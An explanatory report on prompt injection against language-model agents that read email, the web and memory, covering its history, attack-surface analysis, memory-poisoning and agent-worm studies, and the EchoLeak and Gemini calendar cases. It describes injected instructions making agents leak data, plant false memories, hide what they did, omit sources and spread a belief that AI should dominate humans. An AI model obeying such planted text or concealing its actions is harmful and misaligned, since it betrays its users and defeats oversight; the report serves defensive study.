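# The attack surface of language-model agents with delegated authority, and whether attackers have the advantage

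## Agents, delegated authority and why text can act as a command

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what text is likely to come next. A chatbot shows the result to a person on a screen. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading results from tools and choosing its next action until a task is done. Its output can send a message, delete a file or move money without a person having to carry out the action. People and firms now connect agents to their inboxes, browsers and bank accounts. An attacker can misuse that access without stealing a password, by putting text where the agent will read it.

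Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Whether it gives attackers a lasting advantage depends on what owners let their agents do and how the agents' models handle the text they receive.

### The agent loop

Take a small firm whose assistant reads the inbox, searches the web and pays invoices. A software company, the operator, built the assistant and wrote its standing instructions. The firm's owner is the user. One Friday the owner asks the assistant to pay the invoices that came in that week, and the work proceeds like this:

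1. *Request.* The owner types the task in ordinary English.
2. *Context.* The software around the model assembles a single text from the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the owner's request and any earlier conversation. This text, the context, is all the model has to work from.
3. *Tool call.* The model continues the text. What it produces here is a short structured line that names a tool and its inputs, for example a search of the inbox for invoices since Monday. The model cannot open the inbox itself. The surrounding software picks up the line and runs the search with the login details that the firm supplied.
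4. *Tool result.* The software adds whatever came back (subject lines, message bodies, the text of attachments) to the end of the context.
5. *Next action.* The model runs again over the longer text and produces another tool call, such as a web search for a supplier's address or a payment order, or else a closing message to the owner. Until that closing message appears, the software keeps running calls and adding results.

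The assistant's context holds only the operator's and the owner's words until it opens the inbox, which adds the words of everyone who emailed the firm that week. The model computes its next action from all of this text. Some of the emails should influence that action, since the assistant has to take the amount, due date and account number from an invoice. A rule to ignore everything in incoming mail would therefore make the assistant useless. It should take the facts of a payment from the supplier's text but the decision to pay from the owner, and it is difficult to make a model keep the two separate.

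The owner has given the assistant delegated authority, meaning permission to act in the name of a person or firm. The bank receives a payment order from the firm's own account, and the order does not show which sentence in which email led to it.

Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as incoming mail or a web page. The term refers to who wrote the text, not to whether it is malicious, so an honest invoice from a longtime supplier is also untrusted content.

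A consequential action is one that changes something outside the conversation or sends data out, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. Meta's security guidance, reproduced in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*, similarly singles out agents that can "change state or communicate externally". Even a web search sends data out, because the query goes to somebody else's server and could include a customer's name.

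A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. A program with one login form has few such points. The assistant has many more, because its input can come from any stranger who can find the firm's email address or any page that a search might return, and its output includes every consequential action it can take.

### Who attacks whom

People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely, often for the same thing. Asking who writes the hostile text and whom it harms helps to tell them apart.

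In a direct attack, the attacker is the person using the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), reserves the term direct prompt injection for cases where the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones from the application's designer. For example, a customer might attack an online shop by typing a message that makes its support chatbot disclose its standing instructions or run a database command of the customer's choosing.

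In NIST's scheme, a jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the restrictions on what a model will produce. For example, a user jailbreaks a model by persuading it to help with a weapon when it would otherwise refuse.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in untrusted content so that an agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker may never interact with the agent directly. NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed, and divides the harms into loss of availability, integrity and privacy. For the small firm, those would be an assistant that stops working, one that pays the wrong account, and one that mails out the customer list.

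Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed the subject since 2022, addresses the confusion between the two attacks in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison (2024)). He describes jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of it. By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

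Developers train models to refuse certain requests because of what those requests ask for. Paying a supplier £4,000 is not such a request, because it is routine when the owner asks for it and theft when a stranger does, and the wording can be identical. A model could therefore be very hard to jailbreak and still be easy to redirect through its inbox. The owner of a small firm also has little reason to attack the firm's own assistant, so indirect injection is the main worry for an agent of this kind.

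### Where the term came from

The company Preamble found the flaw while using a GPT-3 model for classification tasks and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It later published the correspondence in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days after Preamble's first email, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that message with coining the term, four months before he used it himself.

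The name "prompt injection" caught on after Willison (2022) proposed it on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed an order contained in the sentence. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain such tricks and that the model should carry on translating, but GPT-3 still followed the embedded order. Willison took this seriously because businesses were already building products the same way, by appending a customer's text to a fixed instruction. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

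In all of these cases the person typing was the attacker. The first systematic account of the indirect form came in February 2023 from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a test assistant, running on OpenAI's models, that could search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes between sessions. With GPT-4 it was enough to describe the tools in the opening instructions, and the model then called them as needed. The team planted instructions in the material that the tools returned and watched what followed:

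- An incoming email led the GPT-4 assistant to look through the address book and send the same hostile message on to the contacts in it, which is how a computer worm spreads.
- Instructions that the assistant had saved in its notes took hold again in a fresh session, once the user asked it to read those notes.
- A redirected assistant fetched further orders from a server under the attackers' control (a mock one, in the test), so they could change its task after the first contact.

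Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. They put instructions in a part of a web page that human visitors do not see. Bing Chat then tried to get the user's real name over the course of a conversation, asked again when the user did not answer, and offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text gave only the goal, and the model chose how to persuade the user. They also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known jailbreak but let the same kind of text through when it came from a web page, which blurs the definitions above.

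These were demonstrations in which the team prepared the test assistant's content in advance and reported no attack success rate, so the work showed what could happen in early 2023 but not how often. Instructions hidden in the comments of a software package could steer GitHub's code-completion tool in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The work's lasting contribution was to describe an attack that requires no account on the system and no contact with the victim, only some influence over what the model will retrieve.

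### One sequence of tokens

The comparison with SQL injection is in the name, and it is useful partly because it breaks down at an instructive point.

Programs send commands to databases in SQL. A careless web developer might build a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, for example to look up a customer by the name the visitor typed. A visitor who types characters that end the name early can then add a command of their own, and the database will run it, even if it deletes the customer table. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the command with an empty slot in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it fills the slot, so it can only treat the input as a value to look up. The developer doesn't have to detect hostile input, because if a visitor types a command to delete the table, the database just searches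 for a customer with that name and finds none.

In September 2022, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with instructions in one channel and data in another, but said he had no idea whether anyone could build it. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields. The model still followed instructions placed in the input field. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to his post saying that "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

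Text can act as a command because a model receives instructions and data in a single sequence. Software splits the operator's instructions, the owner's request and the text of an invoice into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them all in that sequence. The model then computes a probability for each token that might come next. NIST says that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

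Developers use special labels to mark where the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool results begin in the sequence, and an outsider usually cannot forge these labels. But a label is one more token for the model to take into account, and how much it influences the model depends on training. It does not constrain what the model can do with the labelled text in the way that the database's slot constrains what the database can do with its contents.

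In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how far labels determine whose words a model takes a text to be. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in every label, so that only the label differed, and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. The classifier could then estimate, for any token, whose words the model was treating it as. Next they took 200 real conversations and put the user's words under the label for tool output, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. If the label determined how the model treated the text, the reading should have changed to "tool". Instead, text that sounded like a user still registered mostly as the user's, with an average reading between 76% and 88% "user" across four open-weight models (two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B).

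Ye and colleagues also varied the framing around a fixed command to send out a file, and found that agents complied far more often when the classifier identified the command as a user's. This is good reason to think the classifier measures something real, though the four models are small compared with the best commercial ones of 2026, and a classifier on internal activity is indirect evidence about how a model works.

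Developers can still lower the risk by training a model to rank its sources, with the operator above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. In the same paper, most of the OpenAI models under attack nearly always ignored a crudely faked user command in a web page. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, more than half of the attempts succeeded. A parameterised query would have treated both versions as data. Training makes a model likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can look for phrasing that makes it fail.

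### "Inherently confusable"

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, wrote that he kept meeting security professionals who thought the two attacks were closely related. He considered this mistake dangerous because it led them to expect the same kind of fix.

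David C's example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. As in SQL injection, data is executed as an instruction. But a database processes data and instructions in different ways, so a fix can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, David C argues, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise the real instructions and marking out the data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and he proposes thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

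He also worries about a repeat of SQL injection, which became known in the late 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases that their builders had not protected. It took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. Firms are now putting language models into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of break-ins if they do so without planning for prompt injection. His argument implies that firms should limit what the system can do. The NCSC was still giving this advice in August 2026, when it urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

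The argument shows convincingly that current models offer no guarantee, but not that they must fail often. The fact that a system predicts tokens does not settle how well it can learn to keep sources apart. Ye and colleagues, whose findings otherwise support the NCSC, treat a clean internal separation as an open research problem. David C himself writes of a "good chance" rather than a certainty.

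OpenAI's public position is similar, with a different emphasis. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison reprinted. Stuckey's long-term goal was an agent that people could trust like their most security-aware colleague. That standard allows a low rate of error, since even careful colleagues sometimes pay a forged invoice and firms still let them handle invoices. Willison objected that a colleague who abuses such trust faces consequences and an AI system does not. The remaining disagreement is about whether a low failure rate is good enough when somebody is actively searching for the failures, and it can't be settled just from the fact that models work by predicting tokens.

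### The compiler that served two masters

David C's "deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by the systems designer Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program with authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. In the paper, Hardy recounts what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

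Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics for Tymshare to a file in a system directory, and Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

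Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use those. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and somebody would have to add every new one to the list. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from Tymshare and another from the customer, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a key to the output file, and Tymshare would give it a key to the statistics file. A customer without a key to the billing file could no longer make the compiler write to it, because a file name alone would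 not grant access.

Much of this applies to the small firm's assistant. A stranger who emails an invoice has no power over the firm's bank account, but the assistant does, and it takes the account number for the payment from the invoice, much as the compiler took a file name from a customer. The bank checks whether the assistant can pay, as the operating system checked whether the compiler could write, and both checks pass because the permission is genuine. No one has to break in, because the program uses its own permission on behalf of the wrong person.

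The comparison fails in other respects, mostly in ways that make the defender's job harder. Hardy's customer controlled only the name of an output file, and no name could have made the compiler do anything except compile and write its output. Text in an email can change which task the assistant pursues and which of its tools it uses. The customer was also the compiler's legitimate user at the time, so the story more closely matches direct injection than an attack by email, where the author is an outsider whom nobody invited to instruct the assistant.

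Capabilities carry over only partly to agents, for a related reason. They worked for the compiler because its programmers could fix in advance which key went with which job. In an agent, the model picks the key after reading the untrusted content. The assistant still can't reach anything the firm hasn't given it a key for, but an email can still lead it to misuse the keys it holds. A programmer can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks one can only reduce how often a language model is confused and how much harm the confusion does, which is why he uses the word "inherently".

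One of Hardy's observations applies to language-model agents unchanged. He insists that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers finished it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence to write in the system directory, although nobody had changed the code. Similarly, a hostile email can fool an assistant that only summarises the firm's mail for the owner into writing a bad summary. If the same assistant, with the same model and instructions, is connected to the bank account, that email can cost the firm money.

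## How each permission adds ways to attack

Connecting the assistant to the bank account gives it one new permission, but any hostile email, invoice or web page it reads could then lead to a payment. Each new permission to act adds a possible attack through every source the agent already reads.

### Weighing the attack surface

Software engineers had to compare attack surfaces long before agents existed. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, wanted to know whether one version of a system was more secure than another, and proposed counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed the idea into a formal measure. It covers only the resources that an attacker can use to cause damage, and sorts them into three kinds:

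- *Methods* are the operations a program can carry out. The assistant's methods are its tools, such as the one that pays invoices.
- *Channels* are the connections through which data enters and leaves. The assistant has email and the web.
- *Data items* are stored things that the program reads or writes, such as files. The assistant has the firm's supplier list and its own saved notes.

Manadhata and Wing score each resource by dividing its potential damage by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. They estimate damage from a method's privileges, a channel's protocol or a data item's type, and effort from the access rights the attacker must first obtain. They then add up the scores separately for methods, channels and data items, which gives three totals.

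In an invented example, the firm's payment tool has a potential damage of 10. If only someone with the owner's password can use it, the effort might be 5, and the tool contributes 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If the assistant can also call the tool after reading the inbox, an attacker needs only the firm's email address. The effort then drops to 1 and the contribution rises to 10, even though the tool and the bank account haven't changed.

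The measure fits an agent imperfectly. Access rights either let someone in or keep them out, but a model follows only some hostile texts. An attacker's effort therefore also includes finding a text that the model will follow, and how much work that takes varies from model to model.

### Counting the paths

A cruder method is to count the paths from untrusted content to consequential actions, without using scores. Suppose the assistant reads four kinds of untrusted content: emails, attachments, web pages and documents that suppliers share with the firm. It can also take five consequential actions: pay an invoice, send an email, delete an email, run a web search and change an account number in the supplier list. A one-step path leads from one source to one action, as when an attachment causes a payment, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 such paths.

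| Permissions | Sources | Actions | One-step paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant as described | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| It also reads calendar invitations | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| It also issues refunds, but reads no invitations | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| It instead gains a chat tool that both reads and posts | 5 | 6 | 30 |

A new source adds five paths and a new action adds four. If an owner lets the assistant read calendar invitations, one of the five new paths leads from a stranger's invitation to the bank account, though the owner may think the permission is harmless because reading changes nothing. The chat tool adds ten paths because it is both a source and an action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, states more generally that each tool increases both what an agent can do and what it is exposed to.

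The count is only a rough guide because it weights every path equally. Any stranger can send an email, but only a supplier with access can edit a shared document. A forged payment could cost the firm thousands of pounds, while a web search might leak no more than a customer's name. Each path also counts only once, although an attacker could word the attack in an unlimited number of ways (see the later section on this).

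Counting one-step paths also leaves out attacks that use several actions in a row. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and concluded that a combination of actions can cause harm even when each is authorised on its own. For example, the assistant might change a supplier's account number on Monday after reading a hostile email, then pay that supplier's genuine invoice to the new account on Friday. Counting every ordered pair of actions gives 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 two-step paths, most of which would be useless. The count is best used to compare a system before and after a change, as Howard and his co-authors did with theirs.

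### The lethal trifecta

Stealing data through an agent takes a particular combination of permissions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three elements: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent, which then sends the private data out. An inbox can supply all three elements, since strangers write to it, it holds the firm's contracts, and the assistant can send mail from it.

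Removing any one element stops this kind of theft. If the assistant can't reach private data, the attacker has none to steal. If it reads only text from the owner and the operator, it never reads the hostile email. If it can't send data out, the attacker receives nothing. The Frontier Model Forum applies this to an email agent, whose deployer could accept mail only from trusted senders, give the agent access to only part of the inbox, or allow outgoing mail only to approved addresses.

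The outgoing route is hard to close because, as Willison points out, any tool that makes a web request can carry data away, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. An assistant that can no longer send email but can still search the web therefore has all three elements. Willison's post lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the specific route the data had taken.

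Other harms need fewer elements. Suppose the firm removes the assistant's permissions to send email and search the web. Twelve of the 20 paths remain, because each of the four sources can still lead to a payment, a deletion or a changed account number. (A payment's reference line could still carry a few words out.) For a deletion, the attacker needs only a text that the assistant reads and the assistant's permission to delete. The deleted messages needn't be secret, and no secret has to leave the firm.

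One of Willison's examples combines the two harms. An email asks an assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Blocking outgoing mail would keep the messages from the attacker but would not stop the deletion. Removing untrusted content would prevent both, but the assistant could no longer process invoices.

### Poisoned memory

The paths so far begin and end within one session. Many agents also save notes for later, so that the owner doesn't have to repeat a preference or a fact. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted instructions could return through such notes. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a case that suits the small firm:

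1. A stranger's email misrepresents the owner's wishes, claiming that outgoing invoices should also go to a certain outside address.
2. The assistant reads the email while summarising the inbox and saves the claim in its notes as the owner's preference.
3. The session ends and the email drops out of the context. Deleting it from the inbox now makes no difference.
4. Weeks later, the owner asks the assistant to send an invoice. The software adds the saved notes to the new context.
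5. The assistant sends the invoice to the customer and to the outside address, and does the same with the next one.

Without memory, the agent might have leaked only one invoice because of the email, but with the note saved, the leak continues until somebody finds it. *ZoneClaw* (2026) reports a test of nearly the same sequence on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent. A false notice about an IT migration entered the agent's memory file alongside three genuine facts, and in the next session the agent added an extra recipient to outgoing mail. A monitor had checked the false notice as the agent was saving it and let it through.

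The claim is part of a stranger's email in the second step, but by the fourth the assistant has saved it as its own record of what the owner wants. Training a model to rank the owner above incoming mail gives little protection once the mail's contents appear under the owner's name. Memory also adds a delayed version of each of the 20 direct paths, bringing the total to 40.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested how often this works, using a real mail server and inboxes that held ordinary messages plus one hostile email. The attacker could send only that email and never saw how the agent responded. To write the hostile emails, the team trained a separate model against a local imitation of a personal agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply did not reveal that it had done so, and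 the memory changed its behaviour in a later session.

The trained attack met all three conditions in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are for background work, where the agent checks mail on a schedule with nobody watching. When a user asked for the mail check, success fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded on either model, so a test of only those would have made both agents look safe.

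The team then had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. Fully successful attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 42 cases to one. But the agent still stored the false memory in 38 cases, and in 27 the memory changed its later behaviour. The request mostly made the attack visible, which helps only if the owner reads the report and acts on it.

Many of the false memories in the test would lead to bad advice, for example about health or money. An attack that plants such memories doesn't need a way to send data out, so breaking up the trifecta doesn't prevent it.

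Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, an article for a Russian security news site, that OpenClaw's developers objected to the study's set-up. They recommend giving untrusted mail to a separate reading agent that has no access to memory, files or commands and passes only a summary to the main assistant, an arrangement Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors had not tested. It would probably block many of their attacks, though a summary can still contain a false claim. The developers also pointed to a public contest in which thousands of hostile emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a model the study had left out because of its cost. Antipov notes that the contest tested data theft and not false memories, so it can't refute the study.

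The July figures are also high partly because the false memory was relevant to the later question in each case. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues instead let the agent go on with ordinary work. They put one hostile passage into a single tool result in the first session of each run, then followed an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna through the remaining sessions, sometimes more than 30. They tested five memory systems. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. After another model had tuned the passage to each memory system, the range was 30.1% to 71.0%.

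Yang and colleagues also traced where the attack fails. Four of the five systems stored the hostile passage in some form in nearly every run. One of these, Graphiti, retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about relationships and can leave out the stored text. When a memory of the untuned passage was retrieved, the agent followed the instruction at most about a quarter of the time. After acting, the agent could save a record of what it had done, which added a second copy of the instruction to memory and made the instruction look like established practice.

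The attack worked less well when the memory already held many ordinary conversations. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work and began with about 50 past sessions in memory, the tuned passage affected no later session with one system, Letta. With another, Memora, it affected at least one later session in 45.2% of runs, but only 5.3% of later tasks. An established assistant may therefore be a harder target than a new one, but one misdirected invoice in twenty would still be a serious problem for the firm.

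### Spread between agents

Memory carries an attack forward in time, and messages between agents carry it to places that the attacker can't reach directly. Suppose the firm adds a bookkeeping agent that reads only what the assistant sends it. The new agent can change salaries, file tax returns and move savings. No stranger can write to it, but an attack can still reach it:

1. A hostile email reaches the assistant, which reads outside mail.
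2. The assistant follows the email and includes the instructions, or its own version of them, in a message to the bookkeeping agent.
3. The bookkeeping agent reads the message as a request from a colleague.
4. It uses a permission that the assistant never had, or passes the instructions on to another agent.

Each of the assistant's four sources can now lead to any of the bookkeeping agent's three actions, which makes 12 new chains. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that when hostile content spreads, both the number of places where it can take effect and the authority that the receiving agent gives it change. The next agent may also belong to a customer or supplier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the firm then cannot see or control the route by which a compromise reaches it.

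*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread in March 2026 on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents. Each trial began with one compromised agent and succeeded if a second agent saved the hostile instructions in its start-up settings, carried them out after a restart and passed them on during normal conversation. Across five models, 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the first attempt alone succeeded in 22% of trials with Kimi-K2.5 and 62% with MiniMax-M2.5.

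In tests of longer chains, capped at five handovers, the attack got through 3.0 to 4.8 on average. It got furthest when agents passed along a fixed file, which arrived unchanged. When agents restated the instructions in their own words, the text became vaguer and less commanding each time.

If every contact succeeds with probability *p*, an outbreak grows when each compromised agent has more than 1/*p* contacts with other agents before somebody cleans that agent up. At a 40% success rate, that means more than 2.5 contacts. Zhang, Wei and their co-authors took their success rates from their own trials but assumed five contacts per round, and projected that the attack would take over most of a network of 40,000 agents. Many real agents exchange messages with no other agent.

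In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellowship programme reached a milder conclusion, judging the risk "real but currently limited". They gave one of six coding agents a belief and an urge to spread it, then checked whether the others adopted it in their memory files. A harmful belief, that AI should dominate humans, spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, the belief usually spread no further than that agent.

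The two studies seem to disagree about warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the most effective written warning in the OpenClaw experiments only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap. A message urging an agent to adopt a cause and recruit others is easy to spot once the agent has been warned. The OpenClaw attack looked like routine set-up advice from a peer, which agents often have good reason to follow. The models differed too, and the OpenClaw study included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it provides little evidence of how those companies' models would respond to the same attack.

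OpenClaw's sandbox, an optional setting that limits what an agent can reach on its computer, stopped the attack completely. Zhang, Wei and colleagues found no public configuration that enabled the controls needed to break the cycle. Blocking only the harmful command was less effective. Some agents refused to run it after a restart but kept passing the instructions to others, so an agent that does no damage itself can still carry an attack to one with wider permissions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads without direct contact between agents. One person's assistant stores the hostile text and later copies it into a new document, and another person's assistant picks it up when that person collaborates on the document.

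## Agents that read and send email

Anyone who finds the small firm's email address can send text that its assistant will read. The firm can't simply block email from strangers, because some of them may be potential customers.

An inbox contains contracts and customer details, and it also gives access to other accounts. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and anyone who obtains the link can take over the account. An assistant that reads the inbox therefore has indirect access to accounts that the owner never connected it to.

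Microsoft (2025), describing its defences against indirect prompt injection, warns that a hijacked assistant could send phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's own account. These messages would therefore pass the usual checks for forged senders.

Ordinary email is full of instructions. Customers ask for quotes, and colleagues ask for files by Friday. The assistant should report these requests to the owner or draft a reply. A hostile request can look just like them, so a filter that searches for commands will either miss attacks or block legitimate email.

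### Calendar invitations and shared documents

An attacker can also send a calendar invitation and write its title, which an assistant reads when the user asks about the day's meetings. Similarly, when the user asks about recent files, an assistant may read a document that an outsider has shared.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The attacks used emails, invitations and shared documents. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and the attack began when the victim asked Gemini an everyday question about messages or meetings. In different demonstrations, Gemini deleted calendar events, leaked emails, started a video stream of the victim over Zoom, and opened the windows of a flat with connected appliances.

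The team attacked only their own accounts and reported no success rates, so their attacks were possible in early 2025, but it is unclear how reliably they worked. On their risk scale, they rated questions about recent emails and upcoming meetings as frequent and questions about recent documents as less frequent, so it may take longer for someone to trigger a hostile document.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the team had recorded all 14 attacks on video. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, checking web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injected instructions. The team had rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

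### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. To answer a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files and chats and adds what it finds to its context. Only a firm's own staff can use it, but in January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak what it had retrieved. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

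Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack had five stages:

1. *Arrival.* An email reached an employee's mailbox. Its instructions seemed to address the employee, and it never mentioned an AI system.
2. *Retrieval.* The employee later asked Copilot a work question. The attackers couldn't know what the question would be, so their email covered many subjects that staff commonly ask about. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
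3. *Selection.* The email's text was now in the context next to the firm's own material. It asked for the most sensitive information there, and Copilot picked that out.
4. *Exit.* Copilot could not send email by itself. Instead, it put the information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, and this request carried the information to the attackers' server.
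5. *Concealment.* Copilot normally refers to the messages it has used. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

The discoverers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

Microsoft had safeguards at several of these stages, and the attack got past each of them:

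| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like a message to a person |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from answers | It did not recognise a less common way of writing links and images |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from elsewhere | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
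| Source references | Show the user where an answer came from | Copilot followed the email's request to leave it out |

The link filter and the list of approved sites failed because of ordinary programming oversights, which programmers can fix completely. The other two failures are harder to fix because they depend on how a model interprets text.

Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a first attempt in April 2025 was not enough and that Microsoft found further problems in May. The repair took five months, which Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, since Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy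 and Gujral, 2025), Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content. This blocks one way of getting data out, but the model may still follow instructions in the next hostile email. In its July 2025 account, Microsoft plans for some injections to succeed and uses fixed rules to block the known ways of getting data out.

There is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed any customer. Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims when the two companies published the flaw on 11 June 2025. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". It also gives two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component.

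Researchers had already used prompt injection to demonstrate data theft from many products before EchoLeak, which Willison described as an extended variant of those attacks. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. EchoLeak was new because the victim didn't have to direct the assistant to a hostile page or file.

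The discoverers' accounts conflict on whether a firm could have protected itself. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Security's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. However, the Q&A on Aim's *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. That setting should have kept the hostile message out of the context, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with email from customers and suppliers.

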